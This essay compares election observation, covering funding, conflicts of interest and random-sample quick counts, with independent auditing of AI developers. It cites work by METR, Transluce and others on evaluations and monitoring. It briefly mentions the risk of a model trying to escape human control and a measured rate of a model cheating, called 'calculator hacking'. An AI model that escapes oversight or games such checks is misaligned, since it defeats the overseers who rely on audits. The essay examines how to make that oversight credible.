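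A contract between a developer and an evaluator does little for employees who talk to the evaluator unless it also limits how the developer can treat them. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them said he was told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, while OpenAI denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees will remember them when an evaluator asks for a frank opinion.

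### Can evaluators refuse to keep secrets?

AI evaluators cannot adopt the ban on confidentiality agreements in full, because leaked model weights can do harm. A well-designed voting system should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works, but publishing test results that show how to get dangerous help from a model is risky. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. The other is that competitors would like to know how it trains models and how much computing power it uses.

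Evaluators can also leak confidential information, so each additional evaluator with access gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. It already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

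Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret is dangerous, embarrassing or merely valuable. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in the November report removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the company on 27 November and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

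Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why publishing evidence matters more for AI than it would in a settled field. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers rarely make safety claims that an evaluator can clearly confirm or refute. An evaluator's private judgement is therefore a poor substitute for published evidence. For example, METR acknowledged that much of the evidence redacted from its own report had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it.

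A workable rule would protect technical secrets but not information about how the audit was conducted. Evaluators could agree to keep model weights, training methods and dangerous test results confidential, with these categories fixed before the audit starts. They would refuse to sign any agreement that stopped them from reporting what they had asked for, whom they could interview or what the developer had withheld. Election observers work under similar limits, since they should not know how an individual voted but can report that officials kept them out of the count.

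Someone other than the developer should also decide whether a disputed item belongs in a protected category. Anthropic currently decides this itself. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full report. That is better than having no appeal, but the committee is not independent of OpenAI. A government institute that can handle secrets, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would be a more convincing judge.

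### What would a public refusal require?

An evaluator who refuses a developer's offer of access, as ODIHR refused Russia's in 2021, needs a public statement of what access was required, or the refusal will look like a private dispute over terms. ODIHR had recommended 500 observers in a June report, so everyone could see how little Russia was offering. AI evaluators could publish a similar needs assessment before negotiations begin, stating which models, records and employees they must have access to in order to answer a particular question.

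The evaluator must also be free to talk about the negotiations. METR's strictest confidentiality level covers even the developer's name. This may be sensible before a model's release, but it also prevents an evaluator from announcing that it has stopped working with that developer. Confidentiality terms should therefore allow an evaluator that leaves to name the developer and explain why, without revealing technical details.

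If one evaluator withdrew, others could take its place. OpenAI has four evaluators, and Anthropic has SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, so either developer could still truthfully say that it had independent evaluators. The Declaration offers only limited help, because endorsers pledge to cooperate but have no duty to stay away together. AI evaluators could go further and agree on a few terms that none of them would accept, such as a ban on disclosing what the developer refused.

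A refusal must also have consequences for the developer. People noticed ODIHR's absence from Russia because OSCE observers had come to every parliamentary election for 28 years. Embedded evaluators have been inside Anthropic and OpenAI for only weeks, and few members of the public would notice if they left. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may help, since companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law requiring outside assessment would give a refusal much more force, because a developer without a willing evaluator would risk breaking it.

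Until then, evaluators should probably refuse less readily than observers do. When ODIHR stayed out of Russia, journalists, parties and voters could still see parts of the election. If evaluators refuse to audit a developer, the public may learn only what the company chooses to publish about its unreleased models.

Auditors need to stop people from mistaking their presence for approval, as paragraph 11 requires of observers. METR has already had to do this, stating in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Transluce announced before its pilot began that its access to OpenAI was "not comparable" to an employee's. That announcement was a useful correction to Altman's promise and a good reason to accept the terms for six weeks.

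That reason would be weaker next time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details. Before they do, Transluce could publish what access it needs, and it could publicly decline to take part if OpenAI offers much less.

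## How are observers kept impartial, and who pays them?

A government can let observers go wherever they ask and still influence them with money, hospitality or the prospect of a job. Rules against this apply to both election observation organisations and the individual observers they send.

For organisations, the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* says in paragraph 6 that a mission should not accept money or "infrastructural support" from the government whose election it is observing. Infrastructural support presumably includes free offices, cars and interpreters. Such help may create a significant conflict of interest and undermine confidence in the findings. Confidence can suffer even if the help doesn't influence the findings, because voters can't check whether it did.

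Under the Declaration, missions should also be ready to disclose their funders, but only "upon appropriate and reasonable requests". A published list would be better. The Declaration includes one for its own drafting, which was supported by the UN, the United States' aid agency, the European Commission, Germany and the Starr Foundation.

Paragraph 6 bans only funding from the host government, so other governments can pay for a mission, even though they may care a great deal about who wins. The preamble requires observation to be free from "bilateral or multilateral considerations" that could conflict with impartiality, but the text does not explain how a mission funded by a foreign government could show that it meets this requirement.

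### What each observer promises

Everyone on a mission, from its leader to an observer who stays for a week, must read the Code of Conduct and sign a pledge to follow it. Observers also state in the pledge that they have no political, economic or other conflict of interest that would interfere with impartial work. They must report any conflicts, and any improper behaviour by colleagues, to the mission's leaders.

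Observers must be impartial even in their leisure time. They must not express a preference for a party or candidate, take sides on any contentious issue in the election, wear party colours or accept anything of value from a political competitor. An action breaks the Code if people could reasonably perceive it as favouring a competitor. For example, an observer who lets a candidate buy dinner breaks the Code even if the observer later writes a damning report.

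The Code also requires observers to base their conclusions on "factual and verifiable evidence", separate it from subjective impressions, and note both what went well and what went badly. They keep and hand in a record of where they went and what they saw, so the mission's leaders can check a sweeping claim against observations from the polling stations it is based on.

Observers cannot share their personal conclusions with the press or the public until the mission has made its statement, unless its leaders tell them to. Otherwise, problems that one observer saw in a single village could make the news before the mission's overall findings. Because the ban ends with the statement, it is much less restrictive than a typical corporate confidentiality agreement.

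If someone raises a concern about a violation, the mission holds an inquiry. It can dismiss an observer or withdraw their accreditation for a serious violation, and the decision "rests solely with the leadership" of the mission. This is practical for a team that has only days to act, and it prevents a hostile government from using the Code to expel observers it dislikes. But the Code gives nobody the job of judging the leaders, provides for no appeal or outside investigator, and has no rule about observers taking a job with the host afterwards.

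### Who pays for election missions?

ODIHR gets most of its money from the governments it observes. All OSCE states contribute to a common budget, which pays for ODIHR's staff and for the specialists on its core teams, whom ODIHR recruits itself. For most other observers, ODIHR asks the OSCE states for a certain number, as it did for Hungary, and each state chooses and pays for the people it sends. A voluntary fund supports observers from states that would otherwise send few or none.

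Technically, Hungary paid part of the cost of its own observation, but its contribution went into a pool with everyone else's and could not buy a particular mission or report. The weakness is that OSCE states approve the budget by consensus, so one unhappy government can hold up the money for all of them.

The EU pays for its missions from its own budget. Member states propose observers and the European Commission makes the final selection. Hosts pay nothing, but many receive EU aid or trade heavily with the EU, so European diplomats are more likely than the host's treasury to put pressure on a mission.

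Neither organisation relies on an individual host for its income. When ODIHR refused to go to Russia in 2021, it didn't lose a fee.

### How the safeguards failed in Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan held a presidential election on 9 October 2013. According to Foreign Policy, President Ilham Aliyev won 85 per cent of the vote and his closest competitor, Jamil Hasanli, won 5.5 per cent. ODIHR reported that the election was "undermined by limitations on freedoms of expression, assembly and association", with significant problems at every stage of election day. Its observers rated the count negatively in 58 per cent of the polling stations where they watched it.

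Delegations from PACE and the European Parliament issued a joint statement that described the process around election day as free, fair and transparent. ODIHR disagreed. Its team had been in the country for weeks, while the parliamentarians had come for a few days. That difference could explain some disagreement about the campaign, but it cannot explain the disagreement about election day, which both groups had watched.

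Critics already called Azerbaijan's gifts and hospitality to European politicians "caviar diplomacy". In 2017, PACE appointed three outside investigators, two of them former judges of the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2018, they reported strong suspicions that some current and former members of PACE had engaged in corrupt activity in Azerbaijan's favour. Their inquiry covered PACE's work on Azerbaijan in general, and its findings do not prove that anyone bought the 2013 statement.

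The ban on host funding could not have prevented this, because a gift to a politician in Strasbourg does not appear in a mission's accounts. The safeguard against personal conflicts of interest failed. It depends on observers to declare their own conflicts and on the mission's leaders to judge them, and in this case both observers and leaders came from assemblies whose members Azerbaijan had been courting for years. ODIHR's separate mission protected the public better. It had its own staff and money, and it immediately published a contrary verdict, despite the groups created to praise the election.

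The same thing could easily happen in AI audits. An evaluator's accounts may show no income from a developer even though the person writing the report owns shares in that developer or hopes to work there.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture would fail paragraph 6. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead an embedded evaluation programme at Anthropic. Faculty's work includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in developing such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly.

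Anthropic acknowledged the drawback and said there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation." According to Stanciuc, it also said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. The lack of other funding is a reasonable argument for starting now, but it doesn't make the evaluator independent in the meantime.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture is very large and could probably afford to lose the work, but it also makes money by helping businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc adds that no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a business that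 its parent company is trying to build. A month later, Anthropic included financial and operational independence from the company under evaluation in its list of what evaluators need. Accenture could separate Faculty's evaluators from its consultants, but outsiders would need to see the rules of that separation before they could rely on it.

METR does not take money from AI companies. Its listed donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator, but Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year. If they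 spend that much, most of the money in embedded evaluation could soon come from a developer and its business partner.

METR has also become stricter about donations. Its founder wrote in an undated post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

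METR still depends on developers for help in kind. They give it free use of their models, which it describes as "significant free tokens", for its evaluations, research and engineering. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also supplies the embedded team's equipment and workspace. An election mission could not accept either kind of help from a host. The equipment is hard to avoid, because no developer will let outsiders keep its secrets on their own laptops. The free tokens are more troubling, because a developer that disliked an audit could withdraw them and make all of METR's other research more expensive. METR could reduce this risk by publishing what the tokens would have cost and paying for any that an audit doesn't require.

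Apollo Research generally asks for fair market value for its evaluations, at least until the field has developed better mechanisms, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects work where payment depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company is kept off that company's evaluation. These limits are sensible, but a developer can still put pressure on an evaluator because it can hire someone else next time.

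### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

Much of the criticism of METR is about its staff. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

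METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, suggests that much of the field would fail this test. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member was once a founding adviser at Transluce, and the chief executive of another evaluator, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same pattern if the companies were BP and Shell.

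Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a close interest in catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to the movement. This complaint differs from Gyges's. Someone with friends at Anthropic might be tempted to go easy on the company, while a donor who fears a catastrophe might prefer an alarming report. These biases could work in opposite directions, but readers have no reason to assume they cancel out.

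Election missions can find outsiders more easily than AI evaluators can, because they can recruit from dozens of countries where people have no stake in the host's politics. AI evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people learned about them at a frontier developer. A rule that excluded everyone with a past job or a friend at a developer would exclude many of the qualified people.

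An evaluator's ties to a developer's competitors matter too. In his later post about AEF-1, Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and that Goodfire is now an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating one of its models.

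Audits can limit the role of experts with conflicts of interest instead of excluding them. When American heart associations write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, in an AI audit, a former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's systems work while colleagues without that history wrote the conclusions.

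### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no specifics.

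The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

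Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a company's information-sharing rules while honestly trying to help an evaluator, particularly if nobody has written down what the evaluator may receive. Without details of what the three shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real leak or used its policy against people it found inconvenient.

The relevant protection is the host's promise in paragraph 12 not to punish informants. The observers' Code would not have helped, because it binds observers, not the officials who talk to them. An AI evaluator's contract could add to the host's promise by letting the evaluator say publicly whether an employee's conversation with it stayed within the agreed terms, since the evaluator knows what the employee said. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back would need some courage to do this. METR agreed to another assignment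 at OpenAI about five weeks after the firings became public.

### Fees, donations, levies or public money?

| Source of money | In elections | In AI audits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the host | Contrary to paragraph 6 | Accenture, Apollo Research | The evaluator wants the next contract. |
| Donations | The Carter Center, in part | METR | Donors may have strong views or shares in AI companies. |
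| Pooled contributions from hosts | ODIHR | None yet | Hosts may try to block the budget. |
| Public money | EU missions | Part of METR's income | Governments have political and commercial interests. |

A levy would keep the one real advantage of fees, which is that the companies creating the risk pay to examine it. Each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on training, and a separate body would choose the evaluators and pay them. The separate body matters more than the fund, because a developer that pays into a pool but still picks its own evaluator can reward a friendly one almost as easily as before.

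ODIHR's experience also suggests that contributions should be compulsory, since a developer could leave a voluntary pool after a bad report, and that no single contributor should be able to block the budget. Both rules would probably need a law. The body that chooses evaluators would be an obvious target for lobbying, so someone would also have to keep it from becoming too close to the developers.

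Public funding removes the need to collect money from developers, but a government may be a developer's customer or want its national champion to do well. It may also lose interest after an election. Donors can lose interest too, but they can pay for an investigation that neither companies nor governments want.

A levy therefore seems the best way to fund regular audits, with donations funding work on the awkward questions. Fees are acceptable for private technical work, such as testing a safeguard before release, but they are a poor way to fund a public verdict on whether the developer is safe.

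### What should an evaluator's code contain?

The observers' Code is a good start, but it lacks rules on equity and later employment. Observers rarely go on to work for the government whose election they watched, but an AI developer is an obvious next employer for its evaluators and may pay them far more. METR's founder wrote that the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder to recruit.

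AEF-1's checklist has other gaps besides recent jobs and pending offers. Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister and takes money from a charity run by the company's investor. No specific question on the checklist would catch either. A stricter code could contain the following clauses:

1. The evaluator accepts no money from the developer for an audit that ends in a public verdict. It accepts free model use only for the audit and publishes its market value.
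2. The evaluator names every donor above a fixed amount, along with any stakes in AI companies that it knows the donor has. METR has a confidentiality policy that covers information about funding as well as model access, so this clause would have to take priority over such policies.
3. Nobody on the audit team holds shares, options or other equity in the developer or a direct competitor, and neither does anyone in their household. Giving the shares to a relative does not count as getting rid of them.
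4. Team members disclose any job or paid consulting for the developer or its competitors in the previous four years. Those who left the developer within the past two can advise the team but not write its conclusions.
5. Anyone who receives a job approach from the developer reports it at once, and leaves the audit if they want to pursue it. For a year after publication, the evaluator announces the name of any team member who joins the developer.
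6. People stay off an audit if they live with, are related to or are in a relationship with an employee of the developer. The report describes other close ties in general terms.
7. Team members base their findings on evidence that a colleague has checked, and do not comment on them publicly until the report is out. After that, they can disagree with it in public as long as they protect technical secrets.
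8. Someone from outside the evaluator investigates alleged violations, including those by its leaders, and publishes the outcome.

A one-year ban on joining the developer would be simpler than the fifth clause, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. Publicity is a weaker deterrent than a ban, but it would at least let readers reassess an old report once they know its author's new employer.

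The fourth clause would be difficult for a small evaluator, which might have only one person who knows how a particular developer trains its models. That person could still explain the technical background, as experts with conflicts of interest do on the heart associations' panels.

The eighth clause would be the easiest to put off, since an evaluator with a good reputation may see no need for an outside investigator. The AI Evaluator Forum would be a poor choice for the role because its members would be judging their friends and former colleagues. A retired judge or financial auditor with no ties to AI would be more convincing. PACE found such people only after four years of damage to its reputation, but an evaluator could appoint them before its first audit.

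## How do observers choose a sample, and what can a sample prove?

Observers with no conflict of interest can still give a false picture of an election if they visit the wrong polling stations or leave before problems occur. At Zambia's general election on 13 August 2026, the EU's election observation mission (EOM) watched voting in 419 polling stations and rated it positively in 98 per cent of them (EU EOM, *Preliminary Statement*, 2026). A week after the vote, the Christian Churches Monitoring Group (CCMG), a coalition of Zambian religious organisations, reported that somebody had added votes to the official results in 30 constituencies.

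The two findings are compatible. The EU's figure describes voting in the places its observers visited. CCMG ran a quick count based on a random sample of all polling stations, and the extra votes it found seem to have entered the results after polling stations finished counting.

### Checklists and hand-picked polling stations

Under ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook*, each pair of short-term observers gets an area and chooses which polling stations to visit there. A pair can visit about ten in a day. The mission keeps its deployment plan secret beforehand so that some visits come as a surprise.

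The two observers fill in one form per visit, so they have to agree on the answers. They record, for example, whether the ballot box was empty at the start, whether officials turned voters away and whether several signatures on the voter list look the same. They also rate the polling station on a four-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". The mission's statistician can then compare the rating with the other answers and spot inconsistencies, such as a team that reported ballot stuffing but still ticked "good".

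These forms make the visits comparable, but the sample still isn't random. Observers may prefer stations near a good road, which could make an election look better than it was. They may also return to a station where they suspect trouble, as ODIHR allows, and fill in another form, which could make the election look worse. Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out.

The EU (2016) tries to limit such bias. Its observers visit at most two stations in the same polling centre, and a data analyst checks whether the visits over-represent cities or particular regions. Some teams deliberately visit prisons or military bases, with guidance to stop these places from counting too heavily in the totals. These precautions are sensible, but they don't give every station a known chance of selection, which a margin of error requires.

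Other missions to Zambia had the same limitation. The Southern African Development Community observed 277 polling stations, about 2 per cent of the country's 13,529, according to SADC's *Preliminary Statement* (2026). A joint mission of the African Union and COMESA, an eastern and southern African trade bloc, observed 740. AU-COMESA's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) says the mission's teams were in eight of the ten provinces, but also that the polling stations they observed were in 226 constituencies, which is every constituency in Zambia. These figures conflict, so readers cannot tell which parts of the country the mission missed.

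Findings from such visits can still be useful. The EU's observers found that the layout did not guarantee a secret vote at 24 per cent of the stations they visited. Officials should fix the problem whatever the national percentage is.

### How does a quick count work?

Organisers of a quick count choose polling stations at random and then find people to go there. Other names for the method include parallel vote tabulation and "process and results verification for transparency" (Pran, 2025, *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation*).

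Two years after the Philippine quick count of 1986, NDI helped Chile's Committee for Free Elections run a quick count of the plebiscite on extending General Augusto Pinochet's presidency. Pinochet's government was in power, so Chileans had good reason to want a figure besides the official one. Voters rejected the extension. By 2002, NDI had helped groups in more than 25 countries, according to *The Quick Count and Election Observation*, the handbook Estok, Nevitte and Cowan wrote for NDI.

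The steps below come from two of its chapters, NDI's *Statistical Principles of a PVT/Quick Count* and NDI's *Collecting and Analyzing Quick Count/PVT Data*.

1. Organisers obtain the sampling frame, a complete and accurate list of polling stations.
2. They decide how precise the estimate must be and calculate how many stations they need. For Peru's 2001 election, the answer was 1,020 out of 90,780.
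3. They draw the stations at random. In Peru this meant one station in every 89, so the organisers could put 89 numbered slips in a hat. They drew 54, then took the 54th station on a randomly ordered list, the 143rd, and so on. They can also stratify the sample, which means dividing the list into groups, such as regions, and drawing at random within each.
4. They recruit and train observers for those exact places. NDI's *Building the Observer Volunteer Network* recommends drawing the sample early for this reason.
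5. Each observer stays at one station all day, reporting first on how it opened and then on the voting, the count and the official result. They phone in the same data three times, to the data centre, a regional coordinator and a private back-up number.
6. A recovery team chases missing reports.
7. Analysts look separately at the capital, other towns and the countryside until new reports stop changing the figures in each.
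8. Before releasing an estimate, they check turnout, missing reports and impossible results, such as 757 votes at a station with a limit of 600. If the leading candidates are closer together than the margin of error, they do not name a winner.

Quick-count observers copy down the result that officials announce at the polling station. They don't count ballots or ask people how they voted. A quick count can therefore expose officials who change the figures later, but its totals will include the effects of bribery or of false ballots already in the box. Observers' reports on procedure help fill this gap. They come from the same random sample, so analysts can check whether mistakes are scattered or follow a pattern, as NDI's *Assessing an Election's Quality with a PVT/Quick Count* explains.

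### What did the quick count find in Zambia?

CCMG placed observers at 1,500 polling stations and received results from 1,491 of them. The official figures fell well outside the estimates CCMG published in its *Independent Assessment of the Accuracy of the Official Results* (2026).

| | CCMG estimate | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% ± 0.6 | 57.2% |
| Hakainde Hichilema, the president | 56.0% ± 1.7 | 60.5% |
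| Brian Mundubile, his main opponent | 42.3% ± 1.7 | 37.9% |

Hichilema won on either set of figures. Africa Confidential's *HH’s poll overkill threatens legitimacy* (2026) reports an emerging consensus that his party panicked because it feared missing the two-thirds parliamentary majority needed to change the constitution.

CCMG also obtained records from the centres where officials added up the votes in four constituencies, which included 24 of its sampled stations. For 13 of these stations, the records matched all the figures announced there. For one, they showed 10 more votes for Mundubile's party, and for the other ten they showed an average of 178 more for the president's party. At Fungulwe Primary School, for example, officials announced 407 votes for the president's party, but the tally centre recorded 808. The EU had observers at 64 of the country's 226 tally centres, according to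 the EU EOM's *Election Observation Update* (2026), but its 98 per cent rating covered only the voting.

In the constituency of Mongu Central, all nine sampled stations matched, but official turnout was 90 per cent, compared with an estimate of 56 per cent. The extra votes probably came from stations outside the sample. A random sample can reveal this kind of fraud even if it contains no altered results, because the unaltered results show what the total should have been.

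Local estimates are much rougher than national ones. CCMG had fewer than seven stations per constituency on average, and some of its local margins of error reached 11 points. It listed only constituencies where official turnout was about ten points or more above the top of the estimated range. That was wise, because in 226 comparisons a few official figures would fall outside the estimated ranges by chance.

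A quick count can also support an official result. CCMG's *Verification Statement* (2016) put Hichilema, who lost that year, at 47.8 per cent of the vote, give or take 2.5 points. The official figure was 47.6 per cent.

### Where does the margin of error come from?

Suppose a country has 10,000 polling stations of equal size. Observers report from 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and a candidate's average share is 52 per cent. Support varies from place to place, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between stations. The formula is:

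margin of error = z × (s ÷ √n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

Here z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, s is the standard deviation, n is the number of stations in the sample and N is the number in the country. The first two terms give 1.96 × 15 ÷ √1,000, or 0.93 points. The last term is the finite-population correction, which is 0.95 because observers have seen a tenth of all the stations. It reduces the margin to about 0.9 points, and it would be zero if observers saw every station.

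The candidate's true share is therefore probably between 51.1 and 52.9 per cent, which is a majority. NDI recommends 99 per cent confidence because a mistaken quick count can do serious damage. That raises z to 2.58 and the margin to about 1.2 points, but the whole range is still above half.

The calculation uses stations rather than voters because neighbours tend to vote alike. If each station had 160 voters, as in Peru, the sample would contain 160,000 people. Treating them as independent would shrink the margin to about a quarter of a point and make the observers far too confident. NDI's calculation for Peru did start from individual voters, though NDI acknowledges that the real margin is larger than this method gives.

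### What if remote stations don't report?

The formula assumes that every sampled station reports, or at least that the missing ones are typical. According to NDI, groups running their first quick count usually get about 75 per cent of their data within roughly three hours, and most of the missing data is from remote areas.

In the example above, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 stations are remote. The candidate averages 40 per cent there and 55 per cent elsewhere, which gives the national figure of 52. A proportionate sample has 200 remote stations and 800 others. If half the remote stations fail to report, the average of the remaining 900 is 53.3 per cent. The margin of error is still only about 0.9 points, so the observers would announce a range of 52.4 to 54.3, which excludes the true figure. Adding more stations in the capital would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

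Analysts can correct this by weighting each group's average by the group's share of the full list. Four-fifths of 55 plus one-fifth of 40 brings the estimate back to 52. NDI also recommends adding spare stations to the sample in advance, at least half of them in rural areas.

Weighting works only if the remote stations that didn't report resemble those that did. Stations that observers miss because of bad weather may be fairly typical, but those they miss because of intimidation probably aren't. In one Zambian constituency, ruling-party supporters chased CCMG's observers away from two polling stations before the count, and no statistical adjustment can recover what happened there.

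### Should AI auditors choose test prompts or sample real sessions?

Most AI tests resemble the targeted visit to a prison or barracks. Experts write prompts they expect to cause trouble and report how often the model misbehaves. The percentage depends on which prompts they wrote, so the public cannot learn from it how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

OpenAI compared this approach with random sampling. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They drew users' messages at random from recent traffic, kept the conversation up to that point and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

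For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the random sample correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. A set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The difficult prompts covered only some of the 20 categories. Across all 20, the random sample was right 84 per cent of the time.

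The method was worse at predicting exact rates. For one release, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. It also predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking", when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how the model's tools behaved. A random sample of real conversations does not help much if the model answers them in unrealistic conditions.

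An auditor who samples sessions that have already taken place avoids this problem, but cannot use them to judge a model before its release.

### What does a clean sample prove?

If an auditor examines 3,000 random sessions and finds no violations, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 violations in 10 million sessions.

An auditor who finds no violations in n random sessions can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. This is the "rule of three". If a proportion p of sessions contains a violation, the chance that n random sessions are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3 ÷ n. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same reasoning at 90 per cent confidence, where about 45 clean runs are enough to show that a failure rate is no higher than 5 per cent.

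| Random sessions, all clean | Highest likely rate | Violations possible in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

A single violation in the 3,000 sessions would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. The rule also depends on the auditor recognising every violation. If the software that checks the sessions misses half the violations, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent, or 20,000 violations.

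Whether such a result is reassuring depends on the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean tests are good evidence about common problems and nearly worthless for rare ones. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 per cent, but it barely helps to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. Ten thousand rude answers in 10 million might be tolerable, while even ten that gave practical help with a biological weapon could be far too many.

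Developers often report zeros that readers cannot interpret this way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected claims of this kind. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted different tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither counted independent sessions. Some claims had no denominator, so "0%" might have meant a small number rounded down. Auditors should always publish the number of sessions, how they chose them and what counted as a violation.

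Even a well-documented sample describes only the traffic it came from. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that statistical guarantees about agents also depend on assumptions that audits do not test. If a developer gives its model a new tool the week after an audit, the old limit may no longer apply.

### Who controls the list of sessions?

CCMG drew its sample from the electoral commission's list of polling stations and published a comparison of the two by province. Lusaka, for instance, had 13.1 per cent of the stations in each. Parties and voters would also notice if their local station were missing from the list, but outsiders cannot check a developer's log in this way.

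What a developer leaves out of a sample can matter more than its size. Williams and colleagues included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They left out employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the interface through which other companies build products on its models. They say clearly that their rates best represent the remaining traffic, but an auditor worried about agents damaging computer systems would find few relevant sessions there.

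An outside auditor could take several precautions, none of which depends on trusting the developer completely:

- The developer publishes the number of sessions for each product and week, including those it excludes, and the auditor compares these totals with billing and computing records.
- Before the draw, the developer gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. The auditor then chooses the random numbers.
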